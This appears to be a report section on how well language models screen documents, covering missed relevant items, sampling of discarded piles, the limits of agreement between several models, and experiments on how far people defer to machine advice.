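Published scores often don't show the most important misses. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reviewed 29 papers on screening with language models. Only seven gave complete counts of hits, misses and false alarms. Five claimed workload savings, but none of the five assigned a penalty for relevant papers the models missed.

In one review of 9,695 articles, the model with the highest accuracy missed 63% of the relevant ones. Madeyski and colleagues prefer a measure that counts a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the best model by that measure missed only 5.8%. RAND's researchers refused to set such a weight for intelligence work, but an office can compare two models without agreeing on an exact figure.

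Two models screened papers for the same medical review, and 172 of the papers were relevant. Llama 3.1 8B missed 90 of these and wrongly flagged 281 irrelevant papers. The larger Athene model missed 125 and wrongly flagged 82. Using Llama would therefore find 35 more relevant papers but require reading 199 more irrelevant ones, or about six for each. Llama is the better choice for an office willing to read six irrelevant documents to find one more relevant one. A manager can decide whether that is acceptable more easily than put a value on a missed report. Neither model would be acceptable for serious work, since both missed more than half of the relevant papers.

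### Sorting reports of cyberattacks

The public test closest to intelligence analysts' work comes from Microsoft. Its threat analysts collect articles about cyberattacks, discard those with too little usable information, rank the rest by urgency and then investigate. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 488 articles that experts had already sorted. Each model worked once from a short description of the incident and once from the full article.

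Recall ranged from 91% to 100%, but precision was only 27% to 40%. The published rates imply that the experts had accepted 99 of the 488 articles, so a system that accepted everything would have had a precision of 20%. The next table gives approximate counts for two of the models, calculated on that basis.

| | Articles flagged | Worthwhile articles found, out of 99 | Articles discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
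| o3-mini, descriptions | 226 | 90 | 262 |
| o3-mini, full articles | 242 | 92 | 246 |
| GPT-4o, descriptions | 273 | 98 | 215 |
| GPT-4o, full articles | 326 | 99 | 162 |

These results can be useful despite the low precision, because GPT-4o discarded a third of the full articles without losing a worthwhile one. How useful they are depends on how quickly an analyst can dismiss the 227 false alarms. Microsoft's analysts said that investigating an incident usually takes several hours, so a false alarm that leads to an investigation can waste that much of an analyst's time.

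Reading the full article lowered precision for all four models, perhaps because a longer text contains more that sounds like a threat. GPT-4o with extra training on the company's own security data also had lower precision than the ordinary version. The models matched the experts' urgency scores only 55% to 60% of the time, which is a concern for an office that reads documents in order of urgency.

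GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o3-mini from early 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. The literature tests give some reason to expect improvement, since Gemini 3.1 Pro found more relevant papers than Gemini 3 while keeping fewer records. But in Kataoka's test, a newer Gemini model missed more at the same threshold, so improvement can't be assumed without testing. Chen and colleagues have released their benchmark, and GPT-4o processed the descriptions in 12 minutes, so a team with a current model could repeat the sorting test in an afternoon.

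### Sampling the discarded pile

An office with no answer set can still estimate what its system misses by reading a random sample of the documents the system discarded. Suppose it discards 10,000 documents, and a reviewer reads 300 of them and finds nothing relevant. If a share *h* of the discarded pile is relevant, the chance of an empty sample is roughly

(1 − *h*)³⁰⁰.

When *h* is 1%, this comes to about 5%. So the office can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the pile is relevant, but that could be 100 of the 10,000 documents. In general, if a sample of *n* documents contains no relevant ones, the relevant share of the pile could be as high as about 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

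How serious it would be to miss 100 documents depends on how many the system found. The next table shows what the office can conclude from the same empty sample in three cases, and how large an empty sample it would need for 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%.

| Relevant documents found among the flags | Recall could be as low as | Empty sample needed to show 80% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91% | about 120 |
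| 100 | 50% | about 1,090 |
| 10 | 9% | about 6,300 |

In the last case the reviewer would have to read almost two-thirds of the discarded pile, which defeats the purpose of screening. The sample is a poor test because it seldom contains rare items, whether or not the system works. At the base rate in RAND's example, a system that missed all ten relevant items in 10,000 would still pass the 300-document check about 74% of the time. The State Department's checks of its cables were more informative because a larger share of the cables, about 2%, had to stay secret.

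In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) screened 42,981 records for a review of research on automated literature reviews. They labeled 2,000 by hand and used these to choose a combination of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The combination found every relevant paper in the test portion. It then flagged 4,165 of the other 40,981 records, and people who checked the flagged records found 1,767 relevant papers. Using the models cut the reading by about 90%.

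Zabaleta and Lin also read 500 of the 36,816 discarded records and found two that were relevant. They call this 0.4% miss rate low, and it is, but across all the discarded records it implies about 147 missed papers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18 to 530. Recall was therefore about 92%, and could have been anywhere from 77% to 99%. The perfect score on the test portion is limited evidence of high recall, because the 2,000 hand-labeled records contained only 52 relevant papers in total.

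In Blair and Maron's 1985 study, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to most requests, so a sample of the whole database would have had to be enormous. They instead sampled the parts of the unretrieved set where they expected to find relevant documents. This method finds more missed documents per hour of reading, but it doesn't count relevant documents elsewhere, so their recall estimate of 20% is an upper limit. An office with a modern system could do something similar by sampling heavily just below the score threshold and lightly further down. It should still include some of the lowest-scoring documents, because a document about something new may not resemble anything the system has learned to flag.

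If a reader misses 13% of relevant documents, as single readers did in Gartlehner's trial, the limit in the 300-document example rises from 1% to about 1.15%. Reviewers could miss more if they know they are reading discards and expect to find nothing. Blair and Maron guarded against this by not telling the lawyers which documents came from the discarded pile.

### Four model runs that agreed and were wrong

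Because sampling is slow, an office might instead run several models and trust the decisions on which they agree. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works. Trained coders read 86 papers on teamwork between people and AI in full and classified the kind of evidence each one offered. For example, a paper might report on people working with an AI system, or provide only theory or background.

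On August 20, 2026, the team asked Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to make the same decisions without the full texts. Each model judged all 86 papers twice, with slightly different information each time. Claude matched the full-text decisions on 55 papers in one round and 58 in the other, and GPT matched them on 45 and 47. Giving every paper the most common label would have matched 42.

All four runs gave the same label to 53 papers, and 17 of those labels (32%) were wrong. Any two runs agreed with each other more often than either agreed with the full-text decisions.

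Claude's better run was right on 36 of the 53 papers on which all the runs agreed (68%) and on 22 of the other 33 (67%), so agreement gave no reason to trust its labels more. GPT's better run was right on the same 36 papers but on only 11 of the other 33 (33%), so in this test its labels were more trustworthy when Claude, the stronger model, agreed with them.

The task was unusually hard. The team had picked papers that were easy to misclassify, and the models saw abstracts for only 40 of the 86, with little more than a title for many of the rest. People had trouble too. When the team first sorted the papers, 74 looked like direct evidence, but 36 of those turned out not to be on a full reading. The error rate of one third for unanimous decisions may therefore not apply elsewhere. But the test does show that adding models can't make up for information that none of them has, and the same limit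 applies to an office that screens only subject lines or summaries.

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, a mathematical paper from November, prove a general version of this. Suppose all the models see a document through the same features, and call that shared view *Z*. Let η(*Z*) be the share of documents with that appearance that are truly relevant. Then any rule for combining the models' answers has an error rate of at least

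E[min(η(*Z*), 1 − η(*Z*))],

where E is the average over all documents. If 10% of documents refer vaguely to "the device", for instance, and 30% of those concern a weapon, models that can't tell the two kinds apart will get at least 3% of all documents wrong. Adding a hundred more such models would not lower that figure. Chang and Zhang also prove that nothing in the pattern of the models' answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one. Someone has to judge actual documents.

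### What overlap between screeners can reveal

Once a person has judged the flagged documents, the office can estimate the total number of relevant ones by recording which screeners found each. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, return them, and count how many fish in the next catch are marked. If hardly any are, the lake must hold many more fish than anyone has caught.

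For two screeners, the estimate is

missed by both = (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both.

Chang and Zhang describe a hypothetical conference that receives 1,000 papers. Three AI reviewers nominate 200 of them, and human experts accept 120 of the 200, a precision of 60%. Because the experts have not read the other 800, precision alone can't narrow recall beyond a range from 13%, if all 800 are acceptable, to 100%, if none are.

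Records of which AI reviewer nominated each paper can be used to estimate how many papers all three reviewers missed. Together, the reviewers nominated 120 accepted papers. Each reviewer nominated 30 that neither of the others did, each pair shared another 6, and all three nominated the remaining 12. Among the papers the third reviewer did not nominate, the first two found 30 each on their own and 6 in common. Multiplying the two separate counts and dividing by the shared count gives an estimated 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 missed papers. Recall is then at most 120 / (120 + 150), or 44%.

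This is an upper limit because screeners tend to find the same easy items and miss the same hard ones, which increases the overlap and makes the formula undercount the misses. The formula also leaves out items that no screener can recognize. Overlap can therefore show that a system is missing many items, but not that it is missing few.

In Figalová's records, for example, two runs of GPT-5.4 both found 247 of the qualifying papers. One run found 14 others, and the second found a different 15. The formula gives an estimate of less than one paper missed by both runs, which would put their combined recall above 99%. But other screeners found at least 40 papers that both runs had missed. For the lead reviewer and the students, whose mistakes were less alike, the formula gives about 11 missed papers. The other screeners found six of those, which suggests that a few more are among the records nobody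 read in full.

The formula can also overestimate misses. If one screener handles Russian documents and another Arabic ones, their finds will barely overlap, and the formula will give a huge number of misses even if both screen perfectly. Chang and Zhang advise applying the formula within each specialty.

Overlap can also help in deciding whether to pay for another reviewer. In the conference example, 90 accepted papers had only one nomination. If a fourth AI reviewer is interchangeable with the first three, it should add at most 90 / 3 = 30 acceptable papers on average. This limit doesn't apply to a different kind of reviewer, which might add more.

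Suppose the conference's experts can read 200 more papers. They could read a random sample of 192 from the 800 that no AI reviewer nominated. If the AI reviewers tend to find the same papers, the sample should contain at least 36 acceptable ones, slightly more than the fourth reviewer could be expected to add. The sample would also let the conference estimate how many acceptable papers the AI reviewers missed, to within 50 papers with 95% confidence, without any assumptions about how the reviewers behave. The fourth reviewer might still require fewer expert readings, because the experts would read only its new nominations.

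An office needs a larger sample when relevant documents are rarer, but not when it adds more models. A margin of 50 in 1,000 is good enough when about 150 papers are missing. If only one document in 1,000 were relevant, the same margin would be 50 times the number of relevant documents.

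## Experiments on how far people defer to machine advice

Nearly every office that screens documents with AI relies on people to catch the machine's errors. Researchers have tested whether people do, in experiments with soldiers, officer cadets, paid online workers and the general public. The results conflict, with some participants trusting the machine too much and others too little.

### Two ways to misjudge a machine

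In 2003, US Patriot missile crews twice shot down friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame failures in automated tracking and identification, along with an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

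The Patriot accidents are examples of automation bias. The Vincennes crew showed algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when following it would give better results.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, trace overreliance largely to attention. People monitor a machine too little when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. An analyst with a queue of flagged reports and a draft due at noon is in this position. But Alberdi et al. (2009) warn against blaming every such error on complacency, because some come from more complex reasoning under uncertainty, which varies with the case, the person's skill and the design of the tool. For example, a reviewer who knows that a tool is usually right about names may sensibly skip checking them and so miss an error.

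People often turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans overall, according to research cited in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025).

A screening tool could cause both too little and too much trust in the same person. An analyst using RAND's System 1 sees false alarms all day and may start to dismiss the tool's flags too quickly, but never sees the relevant images it discarded and so has no experience that would lead them to distrust those decisions.

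### Why readers miss rare items

Looking for something rare is hard even without a machine. A reader who has found nothing relevant in 200 documents expects the next one to be irrelevant too, gives up on it sooner and wants stronger evidence before marking it relevant. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Part of the effect requires no carelessness, as a standard model from signal detection theory shows. Suppose each document gives the reader an impression of relevance. The impressions vary with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 0 for irrelevant documents and *d* for relevant ones. To make as few mistakes as possible at a base rate of *b*, the reader should mark a document only if the impression exceeds

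*d*/2 + ln((1 − *b*)/*b*)/*d*.

The share of relevant documents that the reader misses is then

Φ(ln((1 − *b*)/*b*)/*d* − *d*/2),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. The table applies this to a fairly skilled reader, with *d* = 3. The miss rates come from the model, not from an experiment.

| What the reader looks through | Base rate | Relevant items missed |
|---|---|---|
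| A balanced practice set | 50% | 7% |
| Images flagged by RAND's System 1 | 3% | 37% |
| All incoming images | 0.1% | 79% |
| Images that System 1 discarded | 0.04% | 87% |

The reader has the same ability in every row, and only the amount of evidence the reader needs before marking an item changes. Flagging therefore saves time and also helps the reader, because relevant items are less rare among the flagged items. An office can also change how heavily its readers weigh each kind of mistake. If the reader treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, as Madeyski and colleagues do, the miss rate among System 1's flags falls from 37% to 13%.

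A reviewer who scored 93% on a balanced practice set may do much worse in actual work, so offices should test reviewers at realistic base rates.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these experiments, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft and practiced five times with feedback. They then judged ten more aircraft in seven or ten seconds each, with some features partly or fully hidden.

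After most answers, participants received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. They also chose at random whether the advice was right.

Reliance on the AI was higher among people who knew more about AI, but only up to a point, after which it fell. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index from 0 to 1. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

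The rise is better supported than the fall. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the index, while the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42 (calculated from the published coefficients). The raw averages peaked earlier, near the middle of the sample. Only 25 of roughly 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the estimate for experts depends on very few people.

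Other factors had modest effects. People were 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in the harder rounds, and 1.7 points more likely when the AI was described as extensively tested. Each correct practice answer lowered the chance of switching by about one point.

Participants who switched were not necessarily making an error, though. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and the advice was right about half the time, so for many of them the AI's answer was as good as their own. The experiment is better evidence of willingness to defer than of how often a competent reviewer would let a machine's mistake through.

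### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To find errors and not just switching, they looked at the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide.

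| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

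Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also considered how well the adviser had been tested, which the public hardly did. This habit is useful for an analyst whose tool has a published recall figure.

The 45% and 44% that Kahn and colleagues treat as algorithm aversion probably overstate it. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each, and about four in nine of those rounds came with AI advice, or roughly 1,560 in total. The researchers counted 1,592, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, someone who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

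Why the cadets did better is also unclear. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz says the result suggests that training could be effective, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative" of the military. But the researchers compared two groups that differ in nationality, sex and how they were selected as well as in training, and they didn't train anyone for the experiment.

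The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. It seems to matter more than they suggest, because ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and many people have since seen for themselves how a fluent machine makes mistakes.

Knowledge of AI does not obviously explain the gap either. It had no detectable effect once the researchers controlled for each person's group. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the index of AI background, close to where reliance peaks on Horowitz and Kahn's fitted curve, though the two studies weighted the index differently.

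### Israeli personnel and high-stakes targeting

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface of a real AI system for military targeting and tested how it affected combat decisions. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

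These participants were closer to the real users of such a system than those in the aircraft studies, but the abstract gives no effect sizes. Less aversion to the recommendations is also an improvement only if the recommendations are good, because aversion also falls when an officer is persuaded by an explanation to accept a bad target.

### Correcting figures in company reports

Beck and colleagues used a task much closer to document review. They had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each worker checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, and the researchers scored the workers on the other seven, four of which contained errors.

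Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the correct one. This small amount of extra work led the second group to mark fewer figures as wrong. They accepted more of the AI's errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared in a regression that controlled for other factors.

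Accuracy alone doesn't show how much the mistakes matter, here or in screening systems. An office that cares most about missed errors would prefer the workers who didn't have to enter a correction. Neither group did very well, since a worker who marked every figure as wrong would have scored 57%.

The kind of error mattered far more than the extra work. Workers caught 82% of misspelled or garbled numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors they could find only by applying the definitions, even though the rules were on the screen. Redaction involves both kinds of error. A reviewer can see at a glance that the software blacked out the wrong line, but must understand the law to recognize that a sentence isn't deliberative.

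Workers with a favorable view of AI and automation accepted more of its errors and were less accurate. Skeptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues call attitude the strongest predictor of performance, but they measured it for only 1,230 of the workers. They also could not assign attitudes at random, so skeptics may be better checkers for other reasons.

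A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no meaningful effect, though it was only 0.75 pounds. Seeing three right or three wrong suggestions at the start also didn't change how workers treated later ones, which is mildly encouraging for an office whose tool is right at first. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the supposed AI help made the work better or worse.

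### Why the results differ

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) tried to reconcile similar conflicts in research on AI that explains its recommendations. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in what they judged, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did tasks from their own jobs, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias and four found little or none.

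The count is rough because the list of nine includes one study twice. It also ignores the size of each study, and a small study of experts can easily miss a moderate bias. Still, the pattern makes sense, because online workers earn more by finishing quickly, while doctors and analysts face the consequences of their decisions. Experts also have their own view to compare with the machine's advice.

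The Israeli results fit this pattern, but the stakes probably matter as much as the expertise. In a targeting decision, the person who accepts the machine's advice does the harm. People tend to choose the option they won't be blamed for, which varies with the job. High stakes should make a declassification reviewer wary of a machine's recommendation to release a cable, while a redaction reviewer risks little by accepting a needless redaction. High stakes alone therefore don't predict whether a reviewer will trust the machine too much.

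The annotation experiment shows that people tend to choose whatever takes less work. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people also rely on AI more when a case involves many variables or the evidence is mixed. In the State Department's review, those cases would be the cables that the model marks "unsure". The department's decision to give people no machine verdict on those cables looks wise.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate machines than with machines of varying accuracy. Lijo similarly found that an AI reviewer checks less when told to expect few errors.

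The experiments with online workers probably overstate how often experienced analysts in a screening office would accept a plainly wrong flag. They may be a better guide to how analysts behave at the end of a long shift or when the subject is unfamiliar. None of the four experiments tested working intelligence analysts on a queue of documents.

### The document nobody is shown

In all these experiments, participants saw the machine's advice and could disagree with it. An analyst who reads only flagged documents cannot disagree with a false negative, because they never see the document. Kahn and colleagues state that their design could not test omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers.

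The same software flags and discards documents at the same moment, but the two decisions can fall at different levels of the ten-level automation scale that Ziadeh and Knoche reproduce. A flag is at level 4, where the computer suggests one option and the person decides. In an office that reads only flagged documents, a discard works like level 8, where the computer acts alone and informs the person only if asked. The studies in the survey that asked people to accept or reject a finished recommendation covered only levels 4 and 5.

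In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues treat wrong advice and missing advice as separate failures, and test how people respond the first time each occurs after a run of correct advice. Missing advice is closer to the problem of a missed document. Highlighting can create the same problem within a document. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people who search text or images get tired and start looking only at what the AI has highlighted. A reviewer may then miss an unmarked name on the open page.

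Kahn and colleagues note that people consistently judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. Omissions are therefore easier for analysts to live with, because they have to answer for acting on a false report, but nobody asks them about a report that the software never showed.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why it is hard to check for missing information. The researchers tested AI models that compare a medical note with the transcript of the consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete version and one version with a single error, which was either a missing fact or something they had added or altered.

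A judge that guessed would score the flawed note lower in 50% of the pairs. Across eight ways of setting up the judge, the models did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. The model can look up an added claim in the transcript, but an omission leaves no text to check, and asking "Is anything missing?" doesn't narrow the search.

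Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped it find omissions, while rewording the instructions and taking several votes didn't help much. One version of the listing method caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of complete notes. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. The model still missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact somewhere else.

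These results concern models, and people may not share the weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either. Unlike those physicians, an analyst has nothing to review when the AI discards a document.

An analyst searching for signs of an attack could borrow the listing method by first writing down what the archive should contain if one were coming, such as reports of fuel deliveries, canceled leave and field hospitals, and then looking for each. A missing item would prompt another search. The method works less well here than for medical notes, where the model could draw its list from the full transcript. The analyst has to guess what the unread documents contain, so the method won't turn up a document that nobody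 expected.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Reviewers can decide before they see the machine's answer. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when its recommendation comes first. Letting people form a view and then compare it with the AI's can lead to more appropriate reliance and more accurate decisions. Deciding first would also limit the framing that worries Pfaff. But participants in both aircraft studies answered first and still sometimes abandoned a right answer. Deciding first also takes time, since the reviewer must do the whole task before getting any help.

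In a queue of flagged documents, hiding the score isn't enough to hide the machine's advice, because the reader knows the machine picked every item. An office would also have to mix in some unflagged documents without labeling them. If these made up one in ten documents in the queue, they would add about 11% to the reading.

The same mixing makes checks of the discarded pile more reliable, and those checks are the only remedy that shows what the system threw away. In the signal detection model, a reader who knows that a stack contains only System 1's discards misses 87% of the relevant ones. If the office mixes ten discards into every 100 flagged images, the reader applies nearly the usual standard to all of them and misses about 38%. That assumes the discarded images look as relevant to a person as the flagged ones do, which may be optimistic.

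An office can measure how many relevant documents a reader catches by planting test items. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. If an office planted 50 relevant documents and the reader caught 45, the reader's true catch rate would probably lie between 78% and 97%. Adding eight relevant documents to every 100 of System 1's flags would also raise the share of relevant items from 3% to about 10%, and the model reader would then miss 22% of them instead of 37%.

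Beck and colleagues suggest spreading test items through a task, but none of these studies has tested the idea. The test items have to look real, or readers will learn to spot them. In intelligence work, someone must also make sure that a fake report never ends up in an assessment. An office can also run some test items through the screening software, which tests the software and the reader together.

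Explanations are useful when the reader can check them. For text, Ziadeh and Knoche find that people mostly want to read the source themselves, and that general explanations of how a model works often add effort without improving results. A link from each flag to the exact passage lets readers check the source. Links don't help with passages the software failed to flag, so Ziadeh and Knoche also recommend telling users what the AI is likely to miss. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which reports that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

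Designers can also make disagreeing as easy as agreeing. Letting reviewers accept a redaction with one click but requiring them to type a reason for rejecting it encourages the behavior that Beck and colleagues observed. They suggest having one group judge whether each suggestion is right and another make the corrections. A small office may not have enough people for that, but its reviewers could mark errors quickly and correct them in a separate pass.

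Training has wide official support, but the four experiments offer only indirect evidence that it helps. The cadets' results are promising, but the cadets differed from the comparison group in much more than training. The nine-country results even suggest that a short introduction to AI could increase reliance if it makes people familiar with the technology but not aware of its limits. Training in the subject itself may do more good. The online workers caught most of the errors they could see but missed more than two-thirds of those that required them to apply a rule, and a course on how language models work would not have taught them the rules.
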